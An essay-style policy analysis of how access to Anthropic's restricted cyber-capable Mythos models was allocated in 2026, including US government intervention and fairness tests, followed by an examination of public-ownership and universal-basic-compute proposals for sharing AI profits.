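Anthropic vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. The model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to have time to repair their systems first.

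Eleven outside partners joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for members, who would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to host such work.

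### Europe asks for access

European officials soon wanted access too. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that no European government had access when euro-area finance ministers discussed the model on 4 May. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had already called on the EU to demand access.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic planned to admit about 70 more organisations, but the White House had been blocking the plan for several weeks. The White House feared misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model, and the US Treasury had asked for it.

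On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic gave a clearer criterion this time, that a successful attack on a member's software could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

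SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. European bodies had therefore waited about eight weeks for access.

### June: the US government steps in

A week later, Anthropic released the next generation in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company opened Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

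On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a narrow bypass of Fable's safeguards, which had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. This is Anthropic's account, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

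The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some early members kept the older Mythos Preview after the US order, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, while ENISA lost its access.

On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, put the number at more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies, and noted that the administration had not publicly explained how it chose them.

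OpenAI faced similar limits. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the company released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, but only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It expected to widen access within weeks.

Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that the government had relaxed its controls on Anthropic's models and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Mythos 5 remained restricted. In *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Constellation Research called the lack of a set process for government approval the most important lesson of the affair.

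### Who was choosing by July?

Reports conflict over how much control the government had by mid-July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration gives approvals, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, adds that the government was also involved in the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, and that the White House called participation voluntary.

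"Voluntary" is hard to take at face value because the government had recently forced a company to withdraw two models. A developer that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason to accept suggestions about its customers. Still, CNBC's account relies on anonymous sources, and no published rule gives the White House the final decision.

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America. The uncertainty was a problem for companies that wanted early access, because a company can't correct a weakness in its application if it doesn't know the criteria.

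### Access in December 2026

By December, organisations could apply for Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams on 6 October and moved Glasswing's members into one of them (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Teams need a paid plan, according to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

The current version is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as the public Fable 5.2 and about two thirds less than Mythos Preview. Security and life-science organisations can apply for it. Enterprise customers can also use it through a tool that scans their code. A business that wants the model for ordinary software or office work has to use Fable or another public model instead.

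US agencies gained another means of access on 30 November, when Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that vetted public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for US government work.

Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its models with strong security skills only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners. The two companies therefore divide access in much the same way, with a safeguarded model for the public and a less restricted one for people they have checked.

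### Did the members' access harm everyone else?

The payment of 9 in the two-firm example is due only if one firm's access causes the other's loss, which doesn't describe the banks very well. JPMorganChase does no damage to a German bank by checking its own software. The German bank is in danger from attackers who may get a similar model later, and it would face that danger even if JPMorganChase had been left out too. JPMorganChase's access could still hurt the German bank by making it the easier target, but that harm is probably smaller. The German bank may even gain if members repair software that it also uses.

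Security companies are closer to the example, because being first in their market has value in itself. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had the model at launch, and smaller competitors without it may well have lost business.

The loss may be largest between states, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. A government that fears the NSA may think it loses more from the agency's access than the United States gains. In that case, exclusive access lowers total value, as it does in the example with a loss of 12. But a state that feels protected by the United States may gain from the same access. Such disagreement over who holds the model can make an envy-free payment impossible.

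### The case for keeping the group small

The security argument for restriction is that wide access helps attackers at least as fast as defenders, because defenders have to find and fix many flaws and an attacker needs only one that is still unrepaired. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's concern that the model made large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Simon Willison, a programmer who had no part in the programme, wrote on the day of the launch that the restriction was reasonable because the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison, 2026).

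A bigger group is also harder to secure. Suppose each new member adds a 0.1% chance of a leak that would cost the rest of the world $10 billion (these numbers are also invented). Admitting one member then costs everyone else about $10 million on average. That cost is worth accepting to admit an electricity network that would avoid $50 million in damage, but not a small business that would avoid $50,000. With 150 new members, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%.

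Unauthorised users reached Mythos through private channels soon after the launch, according to The Next Web. That supports strict security requirements, but it also weakens the case for exclusion, because if hostile users are likely to get in anyway, the outsiders who go without access are the law-abiding ones.

Restricting a model can only delay wider access to its capabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, reached a tiny fraction of them.

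### The case made by those left out

The Bundesbank argued that European banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker with Mythos unless they had it too. European supervisors also wanted the same treatment as their American counterparts. The complaint is close to envy in the formal sense, since JPMorganChase had the model and wasn't compensating European banks for going without it.

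Not every outsider wanted the model immediately. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that sudden, broad access could endanger Swiss banks, because the model might report more flaws than their security teams could handle. This is a good reason to admit banks gradually, with support, but it doesn't justify admitting an American bank and no European one.

A rule that favours organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people excludes almost all smaller firms, however badly an attack would hurt them. Smaller firms are also less likely to have specialists who could do the model's work by hand. But many of them depend on software from the big suppliers in the programme, so they benefit when those suppliers repair it.

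### Applying the fairness tests

If all the organisations that needed protection had equal claims, the April division was not envy-free. Members got the model and free credits to run it, while outsiders wanted access and got no compensation for going without. The division wasn't proportional either, unless the outsiders' benefits from other people's repairs were worth at least a fair share of the whole, which is hard to believe for a bank with a lot of its own software.

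However, Anthropic gave priority to the organisations whose failure would do the most harm, much as a hospital treats the most urgent patients first. Under such a rule, an excluded organisation has a legitimate complaint if its failure would do at least as much harm as the failure of one that got in. Some European organisations probably had that complaint in April, and the power and water companies that joined in June were just as critical then. The April list would have been hard to defend as a permanent division, but it was reasonable for a short trial with organisations Anthropic could supervise closely.

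The June order moved further from that criterion, because a hospital network's need for protection has little to do with its users' nationality. A government may have good reasons to keep a dangerous tool from foreign states, but a ban on every foreign national also covers allied agencies and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone was a clear case of levelling down, because it removed envy only by taking access away from those who had it. When the government restored access for more than 100 US organisations, total value rose, but the division was no longer envy-free.

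By the efficiency test, turning away a trustworthy applicant is wasteful unless chips are short or admitting it would increase the risk to others by more than the applicant would gain, because a model is easy to copy. Nobody outside Anthropic and the government can check whether the risk outweighed the gain, because neither has published an estimate of the risk per member. The move to open applications in October suggests that they could admit many more organisations once the checks were in place, but it doesn't show that they could have done so safely in April.

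The procedure was less fair than the outcome. In "I cut, you choose", the person who divides the cake takes the piece the other leaves. Here, the US government influenced who else could use the model while one of its own agencies was using it. The government also seems to have had more than one goal. The Next Web describes its position as restrictive towards others and permissive about its own use. An independent body with published criteria, such as the one Anthropic suggested in April, would have made even an unequal division easier to accept.

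The United States paid Ukraine to keep its missiles off the market, and so bore some of the cost of the restriction it wanted. It gave Anthropic an order instead, which left the company and its customers to bear the cost.

### Did shared findings and patches make up for exclusion?

Repairs to shared software are the best argument that outsiders got something in return. The Next Web reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after a single check with Mythos. Anyone who updates Firefox benefits, whether or not they have access to the model. In terms of the two-firm example, this benefit reduces the payment owed to outsiders.

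How much outsiders gained depends on how many flaws somebody actually repaired. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a security company that tracks software flaws, analysed Anthropic's public record of its findings in November:

| Status in Anthropic's record | Number |
|---|---|
| All reported findings | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
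| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

That is a repair rate of about 0.6%. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Much of the work also fell on the outsiders, because open-source maintainers have to check each report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Poireault (2026) brought the figures to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

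These numbers probably understate the benefit. They leave out repairs that members made to their own systems, and Anthropic's record may lag behind maintainers' fixes. Anthropic says a subset of members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. But those flaws were not necessarily fixed, and many may be in software that outsiders never use.

Anthropic said in June that repair was the slow part, and Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports that outside experts still saw it as the main obstacle in October. If so, adding members would have helped less than the outsiders hoped, unless the new members also had staff to repair what the model found. The months of restriction also protected outsiders only to the extent that members and maintainers used them to finish repairs.

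Patches to shared software also don't fix any flaws unique to an organisation's own code, such as a bank's payment system. On 21 August, Anthropic began letting enterprise customers run Mythos 5 on their own code through a scanning tool (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers get a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because users can't ask for a means of attack.

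This in-kind transfer is better than waiting for someone else's patches, and nobody has to judge whose failure would hurt the most people. Suppose full access is worth 10 to an organisation and the scanning tool is worth 7. If there is no rivalry between the organisation and someone with full access, the tool reduces the envy-free payment between them from 5 to 1.5. The tool's main shortcomings are that it came more than four months after the launch and requires an enterprise plan. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers.

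### Could money have compensated them?

No member paid an outsider. Members could draw on $100 million in credits, while open-source security organisations received $4 million in donations at the launch. By the envy test, subsidising the members made the division less fair. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the subsidy, since it wanted members to search as much critical software as possible and some of that work helped everyone, but JPMorganChase and Microsoft could have afforded to pay.

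An excluded bank with enough money could have hired human experts as a partial substitute for the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen told Anthropic that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, work that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. A bank that needs its systems repaired before attackers get a similar model can't wait that long. Skilled security testers are also scarce, so if hundreds of banks had received cash compensation at once, much of it would have gone into higher fees, just as the cash grants for compute only bid up the price.

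Money compensates best for commercial losses. If a small security company lost customers because its competitors had Mythos, a payment equal to its lost profit would leave it no worse off. A bank could insure part of its own losses from an attack, though its customers might still be unable to pay their rent that week. A government responsible for hospitals and power stations would find it even harder to name a sum it would accept instead of protection.

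The size of the payment would also have been hard to settle. The members' gains depend on attacks that never happened, and the outsiders' losses depend on how soon attackers get a comparable model, so each side could easily have misstated its own figure. Early access to the scanning tool would have avoided most of this dispute, because an organisation gains little by exaggerating how much it wants its own code checked.

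## What would public ownership of AI companies give each person?

Profits are much easier to divide than access to a restricted model, and in 2026 several politicians and companies proposed giving the public a share of AI profits. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would take half of every large AI company and might pay each American about $1,000 a year. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake, which would pay each American about $6 a year at the same rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let people in almost any country buy shares but would not give any away.

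| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's proposal | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | AI companies with over $200 million in annual AI sales | AI companies that volunteer | Anyone who buys shares |
| What they transfer | New shares making up 50% of the company | Donated shares, reportedly 5% | Money, in return for shares |
| Who votes the shares | A seven-member public commission | Undecided | Shareholders, some with many more votes than others |
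| Who gets paid | Americans, in a form Congress chooses | US citizens | Shareholders |
| Who is left out | Foreigners | Foreigners | People with nothing to invest |

### Half of every large AI company

A sovereign wealth fund is a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenue (Schena, 2026). Sanders's fund would start with shares taken from companies instead. The tax in the US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to businesses that sell large AI models, run AI data centres, or make AI chips or advanced robots. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and only the AI part would owe the tax.

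Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own only half the company. The fund would get half of each class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes.

Companies would owe the fund matching shares whenever they issued new ones, even to employees, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund holds $55 billion of that and the new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $50 billion. They lose money unless the $10 billion raises the company's value by at least $20 billion, so they have reason to turn down many worthwhile investments.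 The problem would disappear if the fund paid for its share of each new issue. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, also warns that it would slow innovation.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many board members as those votes allow. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with at most four from any one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the board members they choose could pursue these goals even if that reduced profit.

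Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. It could give this money to people directly or spend some or all of it on health care, education or housing. The often-quoted $1,000 is therefore what each person would get if Congress paid out everything in cash.

The bill is far from becoming law. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since 18 June, when the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. The bill had made no visible progress by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it passed, companies or shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

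### OpenAI's 5%

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. AI companies would donate shares to the fund, and the returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", according to Fortune (2026). In July, The Next Web (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake worth $42.6bn. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wants every leading US developer to give the same percentage. Anthropic, Google and Meta had not said whether they would.

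Nobody has settled whether the government's shares would carry votes. Even if they did, a 5% stake wouldn't give the public much say, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and legally controls it. Altman has told Sanders that he supports public equity but not a 50% stake.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. President Trump has also discussed voluntary stakes. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the president's advisers disagree about where the shares should go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Bessent's option is close to universal basic capital, a proposal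 to give every person income-earning assets such as company shares, but under his plan most adults would get nothing. No agreement had become public by early December.

### Letting the world buy shares

Private companies already lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping them in the lead while encouraging people and governments worldwide to invest in them. A single country might own up to 20% of a company. The host government would still regulate the company but would promise not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. Foreign investors would want that promise to rule out measures like Sanders's bill.

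Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares would have one vote each, class B shares 10, and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could own class B or C shares. Founders might receive class C shares.

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be more equal than a project owned by the US government. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned everything equally and nobody else owned anything, the Gini index, where lower means more equal, would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates an index of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. On the same assumptions, the index under Sanders's bill would be no higher than about 0.94, because investors would keep half of each company.

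The comparison has two weaknesses. Shares in a young AI company are probably much more concentrated than shares in general, because founders and early backers hold so many of them. Also, Bostrom's investors pay for their shares, while Americans in a nationalised project would get theirs free. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares at a fair price gains only if the company later does better than the price implied, and people who can't spare $1,000 don't get that chance. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

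No government has adopted the full model, though Bostrom considers today's system a rough version of it. That system moved a little closer to the full model in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as The Financial Express reports.

### The arithmetic for 340 million people

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, puts the first annual payment at more than $1,000 a person. This table shows a check of that figure and what smaller stakes would pay at the same 5% payout.

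| Stake | Total value | Value per person | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,253 | $63 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6.26 |
| 5% of every business Sanders would tax | $700 billion | $2,059 | $103 |

If half of the taxed businesses is worth $7 trillion, all of them together are worth $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI would make up only about 6% of the fund, so the amount each person gets depends heavily on how many companies take part. A voluntary scheme that only OpenAI joined would barely affect a household's budget.

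The $20,588 would come from the companies' present owners, so it isn't new wealth. Many Americans own some of these shares through pensions or savings. Someone with about $41,000 of them would lose half and receive a part of the fund worth the same amount. People with less would gain overall and people with more would lose, assuming the tax didn't change the companies' value. Nobody could sell their part of the fund or leave it to their children, so it would be less useful than $20,588 of their own shares.

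### How can companies without profits pay a dividend?

Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to send $350 billion to the fund, they would also have to pay $350 billion to their other shareholders, or $700 billion in total.

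Some of the best-known AI companies could not afford a 5% dividend. On all of OpenAI's shares, it would cost $42.6 billion a year. Fortune, citing the writer Ed Zitron, reports that the company lost $38.5 billion in 2025. In May, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion, and the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. If investors valued Anthropic at $1 trillion, a 5% dividend would cost $50 billion a year, more than all of that revenue.

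There are four ways to pay people anyway:

- **Profitable companies pay.** Chipmakers and established technology companies could supply most of the money, but growing companies usually pay out far less than 5% of their value. If the average were 0.5%, each American would get about $103.
- **Loss-making companies use their reserves, borrow or sell new shares.** Company law often allows dividends without current profits if assets sufficiently exceed debts. The public would then be receiving money from lenders and investors, and couldn't do so for long.
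- **The fund sells shares.** Roll Call reports that the fund could not do this, but the text of the US Senate bill only prevents payments from requiring a sale. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years, and the public would lose much of its control.
- **The government borrows.** Congress could pay people now and hope for profits later, with taxpayers covering the interest in the meantime.

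The bill bases the spending limit on market value, not on the cash in the fund. To value a private company, the Treasury could use the price from its latest share sale. A funding round at a higher share price would then raise the permitted payment without adding any cash to the fund.

Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that when reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies stayed unprofitable, he replied that Americans couldn't lose because they wouldn't be buying the stock. That is true of the federal budget, but a family that plans around the payment could lose, and so could a worker whose pension fund lost half of its AI shares.

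### What Alaska's dividend shows

Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Alaska Permanent Fund has over $89 billion. That is roughly $120,000 for each of Alaska's about 740,000 residents, nearly six times as much as Sanders's fund would have per American. Yet the 2025 dividend was no larger than the one Sanders promises, because Alaska's politicians spend most of the money drawn from the fund on public services, as Congress could do with Sanders's fund.

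Norway's fund has more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The fund invests Norway's oil money in thousands of companies around the world so that the country doesn't depend on one industry. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies, so a fall in AI shares would reduce everyone's payment.

The Alaskan evidence suggests that a payment of this size doesn't make people stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had closely matched it before the dividend began. They found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They think some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. A national dividend might have different effects, especially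 if it came from companies whose products were replacing workers.

*Universal Cash and Crime*, by Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer (2020), used the timing of the payments to estimate their effect on crime. It found 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after the payment and 10% more over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, and violent crime didn't change. Over a full year, the effects were small.

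### Do equal payments pass the fairness tests?

If every American gets the same cash payment, no one can envy another person's payment, and each has a proportional share of what the fund pays out. Neither result is guaranteed if Congress spends the money on services instead. A healthy person who rents privately gets little from extra hospitals and public housing, and might well prefer what a sick person or a public tenant receives.

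The division no longer passes the envy test if we include the half of each company that stays in private hands, because nearly anyone would rather have a founder's billions than $1,029 a year. Whether this makes the division unfair depends on whether founders and investors have a stronger claim to their half than everyone else does, and we can't determine that from the envy test.

Control would also remain very unequal. Seven commissioners would vote shares held for 340 million people, who could influence the commissioners only through the president and Congress. The public would still have more influence than under OpenAI's offer. Bostrom points out that shareholders delegate too, since three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest US companies. But unlike those shareholders, Americans couldn't move their money out of the fund if they were unhappy.

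### Public knowledge or private risk?

Sanders's main argument is that the public deserves a share of AI companies. The companies trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations by hundreds of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. The bill's summary quotes Altman saying that models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings". If the public supplied something essential to the models, it seems fair for it to own part of the result.

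Owners can argue that everyone had access to the same books and websites, but few people used them to build a frontier model. Investors also risked billions of dollars. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) lists property rights and the danger of discouraging investment among the main objections to transferring ownership to the public.

Both sides contributed something the model could not exist without, so neither argument leads to a particular percentage. The argument from training data is also weaker for some of the companies in the bill, such as those that make chips or robots, because they owe less to novelists than a company that trained a model on their novels.

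A flat 50% also affects investors unequally. Someone who bought OpenAI shares at the $852 billion valuation in March 2026 would lose half of their money before making any profit, while a founder whose shares cost almost nothing would keep half of an enormous gain. A tax on gains would fit the desert argument better, because it would take most from those whose wealth has grown most and leave recent investors the money they put in.

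### Can the state regulate companies it owns?

The US government restricted the release of several frontier models in 2026. If it also owned shares in AI companies, it would lose money whenever a restriction reduced their value. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations that limit profit. Zuckerman suspects that public ownership appeals to the companies partly for this reason, since they may want protection from regulation and competition.

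The federal government already has some financial interest in AI companies' success, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits. A dividend would make that interest more visible to voters. If the commission slowed down a dangerous project and the fund lost 10% of its value, everyone's payment would fall by about $100. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down and to profit from it, but in such a case the public would have to choose between the two.

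Sanders says the purpose of the stake is to give the public votes. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". A government can already say no through regulation, but Bostrom warns that ordinary rule-making may be too slow if AI advances quickly. He suggests placing government representatives inside the companies, which doesn't require the government to own them.

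In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the government would never want these companies to fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and it would face more pressure to do so if the company's collapse cut every voter's payment.

If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit from approving OpenAI's models sooner. Altman's plan to include every leading company would reduce this incentive to favor one developer, though it wouldn't help a small competitor outside the scheme. Owning half of each company might weaken competition between them, so the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals.

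The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel shows that such investments can pay. Axios reports that Intel's shares rose nearly 400% in the year after the government bought in, although other chip shares also rose strongly. The stake is little guide to conflicts of interest at AI developers, because the government has decided when frontier models may be released but doesn't do the same for Intel's chips. A tax on profits would raise money without giving the state a vote, and would avoid part of the conflict.

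### Americans or everyone?

The desert argument also applies to people outside the US. Sanders's bill traces AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and states that the wealth "must benefit humanity", but it would pay only Americans. A Kenyan journalist whose articles helped train a model would get nothing. Foreign shareholders would lose half of their holdings and receive no dividend.

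The fund's annual $350 billion would come to about $43 a person if it were divided among everyone in the world. That is a small sum in the United States, but about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. If the aim is to do the most good, the case for sending much of the money abroad is strong.

The case for a national dividend is more practical. Congress can tax companies in the United States, and it answers to American voters, who are unlikely to support a tax whose proceeds mostly go to other countries. The US government also bears costs that other governments don't, such as protecting the data centres on its territory. These are reasons to give Americans a larger share, but they don't justify giving everyone else nothing, because a foreigner with an equal claim would then envy an American's share.

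### What Americans think

In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about a proposed law that would require AI companies to give half their shares to a fund "owned by the American public". Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69% supported it, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. The result became widely known in July, when CNBC covered it. Verasight published the poll itself and named no outside sponsor.

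Verasight randomly assigned some respondents to a version that named Sanders, and support in that group was 64%. If the groups were of equal size, the 5-point gap between them is within the margin of error. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, so his name may matter more to them.

The wording probably increased support for the proposal. "Owned by the American public" sounds attractive, and Verasight's description of the question mentions no cost to pension savers, no effect on investment and no alternative such as a higher profits tax. Fewer people would probably support much the same law if it were described as a government commission taking half of the shares in people's retirement accounts. Still, majority support among Republicans for such a radical plan suggests that a public share in AI is popular well beyond Sanders's own supporters.

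## Would a share of compute protect people better than cash?

About two years before OpenAI discussed giving the US government shares, Sam Altman suggested giving people computing power instead of money. Under his proposal, which he called universal basic compute, everyone would get an equal allowance to use, sell or give away. How well this would protect people depends mostly on what happens to the price of compute.

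### From a slice of GPT-7 to collective ownership

Sam Altman called compute "the currency of the future" in March 2024, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Two months later, he wondered on the All-In podcast whether the future would look more like "Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income". He suggested that everyone would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further details. In the All-In interview, he also said that people who simply received money would make good decisions.

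Altman added numbers in July 2025, in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). He imagined AI models producing 20 quintillion tokens of text a year. The ordinary market would get 12 quintillion, and 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally. Each person would get a billion tokens, not the trillion he stated. A trillion each would take 400 times the total output he imagined.

People could sell their tokens or pool them for a project. Altman thought they would want a say in the future as well as a monthly cheque, though he admitted the idea was crazy and might be bad.

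In an interview with The Atlantic on 30 April 2026 (the date is from Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*), Sam Altman said he believed in basic income less than he once had. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes his alternative as "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". He objected that a fixed payment doesn't give people a share of the gains as income shifts from labour to capital, according to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*.

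Altman had helped fund a large study that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Weeks reports that they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent more on health care and education. Their wellbeing improved only briefly. These results don't settle Altman's objection, because the study didn't test what happens when wages fall across the economy.

OpenAI's later statements treat access and ownership separately. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists a personal AGI for everyone on Earth as one goal and the chance of a "meaningful share" in AI's prosperity as part of another. In September, OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) recommended compute credits for new businesses and wider access through schools and libraries. Neither document promises each person a set number of tokens.

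### What would a trillion tokens cost?

The answer depends on the model. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model used here to represent cheap models, cost $0.40 per million when it came out in August 2025.

| Output tokens | Cheap model | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $400 | $40,000 |
| 1 trillion | $400,000 | $40 million |

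Nobody could supply the larger amounts to everyone. A billion Fable tokens for each of 8 billion people would cost $320 trillion at that price, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year.

A promise of tokens therefore means little unless it names the model, because a supplier could switch everyone to a cheaper model and still deliver the billion tokens it promised. Altman has said that the price of tokens will depend on the size of the model and how much reasoning it does, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

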